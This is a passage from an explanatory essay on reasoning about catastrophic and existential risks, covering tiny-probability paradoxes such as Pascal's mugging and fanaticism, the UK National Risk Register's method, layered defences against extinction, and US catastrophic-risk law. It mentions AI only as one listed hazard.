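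Treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty makes the expected loss look a hundred times larger than it is. Islanders who treated the most worried estimate this way would accept almost a million deaths to move the tanks, when the expected loss is 10,000 lives. A government that treated every threat this way would also have to respond to the dangers of its own responses, many of which have more than a 1 per cent chance of ending badly.

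*Worst-Case Thinking*, a 2010 essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, criticizes the general habit of planning around worst cases. When a conference moderator asked for nightmare scenarios, other speakers described attacks on power grids and banks, but Schneier said his nightmare was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. In his view, worst-case thinkers imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain, so they consider only half of the cost-benefit calculation. He says they also expect anyone who disagrees to prove that the nightmare is impossible.

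Schneier adds that people can use worst cases to support any position. A nuclear power station could melt down, but without it the country could run short of power and collapse into anarchy. His most serious example is the decision whether to invade Iraq. If the United States did not invade, Saddam Hussein might use any nuclear weapons he had, but an invasion might destabilise the Middle East and cause widespread violence. The United States invaded in 2003, inspectors found no nuclear weapons, and years of violence followed.

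Much of this criticism is right about the one percent doctrine, maximin and the strong precautionary principle, but it does not apply to people who weigh costs against benefits, as Shulman and Thornley do. Someone who does this can compare Schneier's opposing nightmares, a meltdown and a collapse into anarchy, which are both possible but not equally likely or bad.

Schneier's advice to concentrate on what people know is less useful when there is no past record. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi roughly did concentrate on what they knew. One reader replied that nobody has a probability distribution for fairly unique events, and that a made-up one can be worse than admitting ignorance, as banks found when their models of mortgage losses failed before the financial crisis. Another reader cited the damaged well that was pouring oil into the Gulf of Mexico that month. He thought the industry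 had dismissed a perhaps inevitable accident as unthinkable.

Schneier also thinks whoever proposes a change should have to justify it, and Taleb and colleagues agree when the change is a risky new technology. They disagree about how much proof to require, since Taleb and colleagues want near-certainty of safety where ruin is possible. If the risky technology is already in use, as on the island, the people who want the safeguard are the ones proposing a change.

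### Pascal's mugging

Expected value withstands most of these criticisms, but it has its own problem when the probability is extremely small and the stakes are extremely large.

Bostrom illustrated a problem with maximizing expected value in a 2009 story about Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century philosopher who had argued that even a small chance of heaven is worth more than anything on Earth. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Suppose the reward is a thousand quadrillion days of happy life, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion. The expected gain is 1,000 happy days, so by this rule Pascal should hand over the wallet. If he hesitates, the mugger can promise a larger reward.

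A bigger promise is harder to believe, which helps a little. If Pascal thinks the mugger is a tenth as likely to deliver whenever he promises ten times as much, the expected gain stops growing. But it isn't obvious why Pascal's doubts should grow at that rate, and if they grow any more slowly, a large enough promise will still make paying the mugger worthwhile in expectation.

Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives is similar in form to the mugger's offer in Pascal's mugging. Anyone who dismisses the mugger but accepts Bostrom's claim needs a reason to treat the two differently.

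### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why a rule of ignoring such bets is harder to defend than it seems.

In one thought experiment, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. She accepts, then accepts another trade for 100 years at about 99.8 per cent. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent of its current value. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

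Each trade looked like a good one, yet the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about the value of gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness.** For any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better than the certain benefit.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a very slight fall in its probability.
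- **Non-transitivity.** One option can be better than another, and that one better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Someone with non-transitive preferences could accept all 50,000 trades and then pay to get her first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this possibility aside and examine the drawbacks of the other two.

Timidity is the natural choice for anyone who wants to refuse the mugger. It usually rests on the assumption that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra years or lives add almost nothing. But this limit also affects choices that involve no tiny probabilities. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to the limit. Then a coin toss that gives ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails is better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails, because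 the extra happy years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away.

It also has the strange result that the value of helping people depends on unrelated distant events. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe's total value would already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would be worth almost nothing.

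Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible for losses than for gains. Suppose that, to stop people from obsessing over extinction, we treat the badness of deaths as leveling off at about a billion. A government facing a certain loss of a billion people should then prefer to risk extinction on a coin toss that either saves everyone or kills all 8 billion, since the larger loss is hardly any worse.

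Recklessness also leads to problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value (a half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so the total is infinite. By this measure, the game is better than any result it can have, and a player would exchange whatever she won for a new game. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories lead to this kind of puzzle even if they don't use expected values.

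Reckless people must also value any chance of an infinite prize, such as eternal life, above every ordinary benefit. If a large enough finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize must do so too, however small the chance. The ruin argument raises the same problem for losses because it treats ruin as an infinite harm.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless side of the dilemma, which he calls fanaticism. In his example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to research that has a tiny chance of letting blissful minds run for ever on positronium, an exotic form of matter. He thinks the research is the better option even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

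He knows that most people find this absurd, but doesn't trust their intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results are good evidence that people neglect risks they should care about, but weaker support for the positronium research, because mistakes about probabilities of 1 per cent don't show that anyone is mistaken about probabilities of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

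His main argument is that the alternatives are worse. One problem he finds with them involves the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still know little. In his example, somebody who rejects fanaticism prefers a certain gain of one life to a one in a million chance of an enormous gain. He then adds to both options the value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley, which neither choice can affect.

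If that value is uncertain enough, the gamble is more likely than saving one life for certain to bring the total above any given level. Saving one life for certain makes a difference at a given level only if the total would otherwise fall short of it by less than one life. If the possible totals are spread over millions of lives, with fat tails, such a narrow shortfall is less likely than the gamble paying off. Under most theories of choice, including cautious ones, an option is better if it is at least as likely to exceed every level and more likely to exceed some.

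So the cautious person should now take the gamble. But she knows that if she spent years studying the Indus Valley and found out exactly what its history was worth, she would prefer the certain life again, whatever she learned. Wilkinson thinks it is deeply irrational to make a choice that any further information would reverse, and more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument assumes that value adds up across all places and times. Many people reject this, although Wilkinson thinks similar problems arise for other views. His position also does not solve the St Petersburg puzzle. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the value of the future may be so uncertain that neither ordinary expected value theory nor several proposed extensions can evaluate it, though he thinks a stronger extension can. Until philosophers agree on an extension, even someone willing to accept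 whatever expected value theory implies may be unable to use it to evaluate the future.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes the simpler solution of treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He calls it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in 1714. Later in the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly a healthy fifty-six-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men do not worry about it.

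According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that people live only once, so their wins and losses on long shots may never average out. A person taking one-in-a-million chances would need about 700,000 attempts, more than a lifetime allows, to have an even chance of winning once.

Wilkinson replies that what matters morally is how the whole world goes, which depends on the decisions of countless people. If they all maximise expected value, some of their unlikely gambles will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value throughout a long series of decisions. Neither reply helps much when the chance of success is something like 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because even if everyone who has ever lived had taken such a gamble every second, almost certainly none would have succeeded.

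The threshold creates more serious difficulties. Islanders who adopted Buffon's figure would ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, even if sacrificing one life would prevent an expected loss of 10. They would also ignore each of a hundred independent dangers of that size, though the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude a possibility also stop caring how small its probability is. They would be indifferent between a risk of 1 in 20,000 and one of 1 in a billion.

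How one describes the outcomes also matters. "Ten more years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a tiny probability, and someone who ignored them all would see no value in the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only a gamble's very best and very worst results, up to a small total probability, except to break ties. Even then, a chance of creating one life that is just above the threshold is at least as good as a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below it.

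Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that no precise version of the idea works, because each one leads either to fanatical choices after all or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary between situations doesn't avoid the problem.

### How small the probabilities are

Many existential-risk researchers reply that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Even the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, ten times the yearly chance of a fire in the insured £200,000 house.

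Decisions, though, should depend on how much an action changes the chance of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion package for the US government to lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. That reduction is ten times Buffon's threshold, and justifying the package doesn't require counting future generations.

One person's contribution has a much smaller chance of preventing the catastrophe, about 1 in 400 billion for someone who pays $1,000 towards the package, if the benefits are proportional to the money. But because the catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, the package costs at most $80,000 for each life it saves in expectation, and her contribution saves lives at the same expected cost. If all the contributors ignored their own tiny chances, there would be no package. According to a summary of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's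 working paper on the subject, the case for caring about the far future can hold even if people discount small probabilities.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the far future, compare such efforts to wearing a seatbelt or a cycle helmet, which people sensibly do to guard against very small risks. The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that these precautions are sensible, but objects that doing something as easy as wearing a seatbelt does not justify unlimited sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a huge benefit.

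So the problem of tiny probabilities remains for projects that are worth their cost only because of an astronomical number of future lives. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and lowers the risk of extinction by Bostrom's millionth of one percentage point. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, it saves 80 lives in expectation at $12.5 million each, slightly more than the $11.8 million that the US Department of Transportation would pay. Including 10¹⁶ future lives lowers the cost to $10 a life. Anyone who funds the project for that reason must also decide whether to fund one with a much smaller probability of saving 10⁵⁰ lives.

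## Choosing worst-case scenarios and building layers of defence

The islanders in the last section had only one accident to consider. A real government could list thousands of possible disasters, each ranging from mild to terrible, and it has to pick some of them before it can weigh any costs and benefits.

### The UK National Risk Register

Britain publishes its choices. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out in July, is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's own ranking of the dangers facing the country. It holds 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A risk reaches the final chart in five steps:

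1. A government department or agency takes charge of the risk as its "owner".
2. The owner writes a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version of the event once planners have set aside highly unlikely extremes.
3. Officials estimate how likely that scenario is. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years ahead for malicious acts, because those threats change faster.
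4. They score its impact from 1 to 5, looking at human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the score.
5. Panels of experts from industry, local bodies, charities and universities challenge the result.

Most of the outcome depends on the second step. According to an internal description of the method released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence such as intelligence reports, good data or historical precedent. Every risk owner has to follow the same instruction, so that nobody compares the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that knocks out electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the scenario for a pandemic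 of an unknown disease, half the population, or about 35 million people, falls ill.

The likelihood scores cover wide bands. The last column converts them to yearly chances for the risks that officials assess over five years:

| Score | Likelihood over the period | Yearly chance, if the period is five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1 in 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 |
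| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to about 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 5–25% | About 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1 in 18 |

The unknown-disease pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which puts it among the most serious risks in the register. A national power cut also scores 5 for impact but is much less likely.

### What the register leaves out

Existential risks fall at the ends of both scales, where very different risks get the same score. The forecasting tournament's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, or about 0.06 per cent over five years. That would score 1 for likelihood, as would a risk a million times smaller. The impact scale stops at 5, so a disaster that kills 100,000 people gets the same score as one that kills everybody.

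This matters if anyone uses the chart to set priorities. The superforecasters' figure implies about 44,000 expected British deaths from extinction over five years. An accident with a 20 per cent chance of killing 2,000 people implies 400 expected deaths, yet it would sit three rows higher for likelihood.

The two time horizons also distort comparisons. If a flood and a cyber attack each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, the flood scores 4 because its likelihood is assessed over five years (9.6 per cent), while the attack scores 3 because its likelihood is assessed over two (4 per cent).

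The UK government covers slow dangers in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It includes AI as well as problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which do harm over many years and make sudden emergencies more likely and more severe. When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the security minister Jarvis (2026) pointed to AI's treatment as a chronic risk in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*. The register's scores also concentrate on harm inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains for the 2023 edition.

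Officials still learn a good deal from recent events. The 2026 guide cites the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the worldwide computer failure of July 2024 and reported cyber attacks on water companies as reasons for changes. Planners have more difficulty finding the evidence the method requires when an event has no precedent. It can be possible, as with the pandemic scenario, which concerns a pathogen that nobody has identified, but there planners can draw on many earlier pandemics.

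The register still suits its purpose. Emergency planners need to know how many generators and hospital beds to have ready, and a scenario in which nobody survives doesn't help them with that. The register becomes a problem only if people mistake it for a complete list of what could go wrong.

### Possibilistic thinking

In *Worst Cases* (2005), the American sociologist Lee Clarke contrasts probabilistic thinking, which focuses on how likely an event is, with worst-case thinking, which gives more weight to its consequences. In his 2008 article *Possibilistic thinking*, he argues that large disasters do not form a meaningful distribution like a normal curve, so people who define rationality by probabilities alone have too little to reason from. He wants planners to start with consequences but still consider likelihood, using worst-case thinking to balance probabilistic thinking.

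A hospital manager could ask what would happen if the building lost power for two weeks, without first deciding whether the cause would be a storm, a cyber attack or a solar flare. She might find that the backup generators run on fuel from a depot whose pumps need mains electricity. That is worth knowing whatever the probabilities are, and she would have been less likely to discover it by studying past power cuts that lasted an hour.

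Possibilistic thinking is much less useful for deciding how much to spend, because it doesn't separate likely scenarios from unlikely ones. Schneier's complaint about worst-case thinking applies to anyone who considers only what is possible.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that describing catastrophic pandemics or nuclear annihilation in terms of probabilities is misleading, and that we can talk about them only in stories. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a proposal for reforming American regulation, Phillips-Robins (2022) rejects this idea of "deep uncertainty", drawing on Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had probabilities even when they deny having any. For example, someone who says that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway but still takes it to work is acting as if the chance were low.

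A more formal version is the Dutch book argument. Suppose a person pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if there is a pandemic in the next ten years, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if there isn't. She has paid £1.20 and will get back £1 whatever happens. She can be safe from such losses only if she accepts bets as if her probabilities added up to 100 per cent. Critics answer that a sensible person can refuse strange bets. Phillips-Robins replies that a policymaker can't refuse to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice.

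He is right that the choice is unavoidable, but it doesn't reveal a precise probability. A minister who spends £1 billion on a stockpile that would prevent a £100 billion loss behaves as if the chance of needing it were at least 1 per cent. She would make the same choice at 2 per cent or at 40. She therefore doesn't need an exact figure if every plausible estimate is on the same side of 1 per cent. If the estimates fall on both sides, she needs a more precise probability, which a scenario can't give her.

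### Three layers of defence

Most bad events, including most unprecedented ones, have practically no chance of killing everybody. Existential-risk researchers can therefore narrow the list further by asking what sets the exceptions apart. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) argues that a risk has to get through three layers of defence to cause extinction.

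The first is prevention, which stops the catastrophe from starting. The second is response, which stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. The third is resilience, which keeps some people alive and able to rebuild after a global catastrophe has happened. For any one risk, the probability of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

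Suppose an engineered virus has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and starting a serious outbreak this century. If that happens, there is a 20 per cent chance that health services fail to contain it, and if they fail, a 5 per cent chance that nobody survives in the long run. The risk of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent.

Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which layer's failure rate people can halve the most times with a given budget. Reductions in percentage points are a poor guide, because lowering *c* from 10 to 9 per cent cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth, while lowering *e* from 5 to 4 per cent cuts it by a fifth.

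Halving a layer's failure rate usually gets more expensive each time, which favours spreading a large budget across layers. Suppose there are three layers, and in each the first halving costs £1 billion, the second £2 billion and the third £4 billion. With £3 billion, a government could halve one layer's failure rate twice and divide the risk by four, or halve all three once and divide it by eight. With £9 billion, it could halve all three twice and divide the risk by 64. With only £1 billion, it could afford just one halving, so it would have to spend the whole budget on one layer.

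Some layers of defence are not worth funding against certain risks. For example, a large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost at once, so *g* is close to 1 and hard to reduce. The money is better spent on finding asteroids, learning to deflect them, and securing food supplies for survivors.

The formula counts only extinction, but preventing an outbreak in the laboratory also saves the people it would have killed before it spread worldwide. Anyone who cares about those deaths too has an additional reason to favour prevention.

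### How a risk gets through

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then sort risks by how they get past each layer. A risk may get past prevention because no human causes it, because nobody foresaw the harm, because of an accident, or because somebody wanted it to happen. When many people are involved, they may not know about the damage, as with asbestos, or may know about it but fail to cooperate.

At the second layer of defence, some risks are large from the start, some grow in a few big steps, and others spread in many small ones. Nuclear war grows in a few big steps, since a few people can set off a whole arsenal. Epidemics spread in small steps, which gives health services more chances to intervene, and early interventions help more than late ones.

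At the last layer of defence, a danger can kill everyone directly only if it is everywhere, if people carry it with them, or if someone is hunting for survivors. Otherwise it can do so only indirectly, by making the planet unfit to live on or destroying an ability that people need in the long run.

Two disasters of the same type can therefore need different defences. A faulty warning system might start a nuclear war whose smoke ruins harvests around the world. More reliable sensors would help prevent that war, and stored food would help people survive it. Alternatively, a conventional war might escalate to a nuclear one that leaves plenty of survivors, who never rebuild and later die in a disaster that an advanced society could have avoided. Better sensors would not prevent that escalation, and seeds, tools and technical knowledge would be more useful to the survivors than stored food.

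Researchers disagree about how much shelters would add. The philosopher Karim Jebari has suggested permanently staffed underground refuges. Nick Beckstead argues that they would make only a limited difference, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

### When one cause weakens every layer

The multiplication is correct only if *g* and *e* are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have already failed. The circumstances in which the earlier layers fail often make the later layers more likely to fail too.

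Return to the engineered virus, and suppose that there is also a 10 per cent chance of a war between major powers. Laboratories would then be less safe, governments would share less information, and food stores would be lower. With invented figures for the war, the result is:

| | Outbreak (*c*) | Becomes global (*g*) | Nobody survives (*e*) | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No major war (90% likely) | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
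| Major war (10% likely) | 40% | 60% | 25% | 6% |
| Average of each layer, then multiplied | 13% | 24% | 7% | 0.22% |
| Correct overall figures | 13% | 32% | 16% | 0.69% |

Even if three teams of analysts each correctly estimated the average failure rate of one layer, multiplying their estimates would give less than a third of the true risk, because the layers' failures are linked. The reactor in the earlier example had the same problem. Its four power supplies looked independent, but a wave flooded them all.

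In this example, 87 per cent of the extinction risk comes from the case with a war, although the calculation includes no deaths from the war itself. Preventing the war would reduce the risk from 0.69 to 0.1 per cent, almost as much as halving it three times. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions "risk factors", and think it is an open question whether reducing them does more good than working on particular hazards.

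They illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Planes had been diverted there because of a terrorist attack at another airport, and the congestion meant that they could no longer taxi and take off on separate routes. The attack removed this precaution against a collision but did not itself cause the collision.

Defences can also interfere with each other. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of how to divide a budget leaves out such interactions.

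### Vulnerability and exposure

Other researchers think the field has paid too much attention to spectacular events in the first place. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, take a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness in human society that makes it more likely to succumb, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the contact between the two, which here means that the buildings stand in an earthquake zone.

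The formula is more a way to organise questions than a calculation, because a society's vulnerability has no unit of measurement. Numbers can still illustrate its point. Suppose volcanic dust cuts the world's harvests by 10 per cent for two years, a loss of about two and a half months' food. If countries hold three months of reserves and share them, people can get through. But suppose traders and governments have let reserves run down to one month through a series of decisions to save money on storage, none of which looked catastrophic. The same eruption then causes a famine.

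Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into four kinds:

| Kind | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human | Constant need for food, water and air |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | No working system to deflect asteroids |
| Active | The way people have arranged things | Reliance on a few staple crops, or on centralised power grids |
| Intended | Somebody keeps it for a purpose | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning |

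The last kind follows from the logic of deterrence. The economist Kenneth Boulding observed that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if there were no chance of them going off. Nuclear states accept some danger of an accidental war to make their threats believable.

Past civilisations often declined slowly as several problems made each other worse, until even a small shock could bring them down. Liu and colleagues therefore worry that a technical solution to one hazard will give politicians an excuse to do nothing more. A new vaccine factory, for example, does little for people who distrust their government too much to accept a vaccine.

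Liu and colleagues concede that this approach would not help with some hazards. If a high-energy physics accident destroyed the planet, the quality of society's institutions would not matter. For other hazards, their argument overlaps with the risk factors of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who start from a hazard and ask what could stop it. Liu and colleagues focus more on what is wrong with the society it hits.

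The weakness of the broader view is that nearly every social problem becomes a possible contributor to extinction, and a government can't treat them all as urgent. Liu and colleagues suggest that slow failures may be more likely than a single blow but do not estimate by how much. The collapses they cite were regional, and people elsewhere carried on. A slow decline would be existential only if something also prevented recovery, which few researchers expect.

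### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

Climate change is the hardest case for choosing scenarios because it is a hazard itself and also steadily weakens people's ability to cope with other hazards. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues called the possibility that warming could lead to worldwide collapse or even extinction a "dangerously underexplored topic". They cited literature analyses which found that warming of 3°C or more received less attention than its likelihood deserved.

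Kemp and his colleagues were mostly concerned with indirect effects. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C. In one scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, about 2 billion would by 2070. Some of those places are in states with nuclear weapons. The researchers proposed studying how climate change might cause mass extinctions, how it might kill large numbers of people, how famine, conflict and financial crises could trigger one another, and how to combine all this with other global dangers in a single assessment.

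Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that extreme scenarios were already over-represented. Thousands of studies have used the RCP8.5 pathway, in which the world burns far more coal than now seems plausible and warms by more than 4°C by 2100. Many presented this worst case as what would happen without new policies, which gave readers an exaggerated idea of how much warming to expect.

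Kemp and his colleagues stood by their view that catastrophic climate risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. The two sides were largely counting different things. A paper that uses RCP8.5 to calculate maize yields in 2090 counts as a study of extreme emissions, but it doesn't examine whether a failed harvest could start a war. So extreme emissions can be over-represented while their worst social consequences are hardly studied.

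Moderate emissions could also cause the severe warming people now associate with RCP8.5 if, as Weitzman feared, the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than most scientists expect. The critics' objection is a good reason to state how likely a scenario is and to stop describing extreme ones as normal, but a weaker reason not to study them.

### When the scenario is wrong

The next disaster will probably differ from whatever scenario planners choose. The Cabinet Office notes in the 2023 register that Britain's pandemic scenarios before 2020 were based on an illness like influenza. The next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus, and the public inquiry concluded in its 2024 report on preparedness that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

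Planners can guard against such mistakes by preparing for consequences that many disasters share. Very different events can cut off electricity, fill hospitals or stop food deliveries. The UK government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any of these events.

A simple example shows the advantage of a defence that works against several hazards. Suppose three hazards each have a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, so expected deaths are 30,000. For the same money, a government can halve the chance of the first hazard or build a reserve that cuts deaths from all three by a fifth. The specialised measure saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and the reserve saves slightly more, at 6,000. If the experts overestimated the first hazard tenfold, the specialised measure saves only 500 lives, while the reserve still saves 4,200. The reserve would also help in a fourth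 disaster that nobody had listed.

Food reserves come close to this ideal because they would help people survive one or more bad harvests, whether the cause was a volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or a crop disease. Disease surveillance works against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, since doctors need to notice a new illness early whatever its origin. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, makes a similar case for resilience in general. It concludes that the plausibility of extinction from nuclear war or pandemics is unclear, but argues that a civilisation that deals with them well will have more resources and better institutions for handling later threats.

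General measures have limits, though. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well parts of the world would withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyber attacks and other catastrophes, and finds that nowhere is resilient to all of them. Australia does best overall, but even Australia would need trade and international cooperation. The qualities that help also conflict with each other. An isolated island, for example, has a good chance of keeping out a disease but may struggle to get spare parts afterwards.

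Some dangers also need a specialised defence. Stored grain cannot deflect an asteroid, and a telescope survey that finds one decades in advance may be more useful than any reserve. Even a general plan has to work in the emergency it is meant for, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

### Who chooses the scenarios

Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer had earlier raised a more basic objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built its own values into the study of existential risk. They called these values the "techno-utopian approach", which combines utilitarian ethics, enthusiasm for transforming humanity through technology, and a strong priority for the distant future.

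Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Someone content with a stable, modest and happy civilisation would not, and might worry more about the risks of pursuing further technology. This disagreement illustrates why Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from what would be lost, and to give more people a say in which risks society accepts.

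The forecasting tournament gives their concern some support, since the experts were more worried than the superforecasters and had closer ties to effective altruism. This suggests that a differently recruited group of experts would produce a different list, though it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

A partial reply is that the case for preparing for the main scenarios doesn't depend on the disputed values. A pandemic or nuclear war that killed billions would be terrible on almost any moral view, and Shulman and Thornley justify spending to guard against such events with the same cost-benefit rules that governments apply to road safety. The values matter more for unusual cases, such as permanent stagnation, and for how much to spend beyond what the benefits to people alive today would justify.

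Wider participation also might not lead to better choices. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, a brief prompt changed what many people thought about extinction, so whoever wrote the briefing for a citizens' assembly would have a good deal of influence. But this is a reason to design the assembly carefully, and small groups of experts have the same problem. Officials and their chosen panels decide what goes into the British register, though they at least answer to an elected government, and anyone can read the published version and object to it.

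### Catastrophic risk in US law and guidance

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm human civilisation or set it back on a global scale. It defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks every ten years, to prepare a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, and to test that strategy in an exercise.

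The first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) by the research organisation RAND, covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. The act requires officials to study and plan for these dangers, but it doesn't set a tolerable level of risk or require other agencies to reduce the risks.

Agencies that write regulations follow a different document, Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to comparing costs and benefits. In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed adding explicit guidance on catastrophic and existential risks. He wanted agencies to estimate costs and benefits numerically and also explain their reasoning in words, because a calculation that multiplies a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss shouldn't settle a decision alone. He rejected the precautionary principle as too vague to apply and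 thought it had no chance of replacing cost-benefit analysis in Washington.

He also noted that the circular applies only to formal rules, so an agency that never proposes a rule about pandemics doesn't have to calculate the benefit of one. He suggested an executive order requiring agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field. Some agencies ignore risks below a fixed probability, and the Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

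The budget office did revise the circular in 2023, and the change that mattered most for distant catastrophes was a lower discount rate, the rate at which future benefits lose value in the calculation. The 2003 version had used 3 and 7 per cent, and the new one used 2 per cent as its standard rate. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. The effect on a measure that prevents $1 trillion of damage a hundred years from now is very large:

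| Discount rate | Present value of preventing $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | $138 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion |
| 7% | $1.2 billion |

The 2003 version lets agencies add a calculation with a lower discount rate when a rule has important effects on future generations. The choice of rate matters much less for a catastrophe that might come within ten years, and Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test even at 7 per cent.

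In March 2025 Trump also ordered officials to draw up a National Risk Register of threats to American infrastructure and to review policy with the aim of moving from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one. The new approach could direct money to the most serious threats, provided the officials who write the register identify them correctly.

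## Two hazards without precedent: advanced AI and mirror bacteria

For some hazards, the officials who draw up such a register have no past cases to work from. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but researchers want governments to plan for both. Biologists can explain fairly precisely how a mirror bacterium might do harm, but people who worry about AI often can't do the same, which makes worst-case planning harder for AI.

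### The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria

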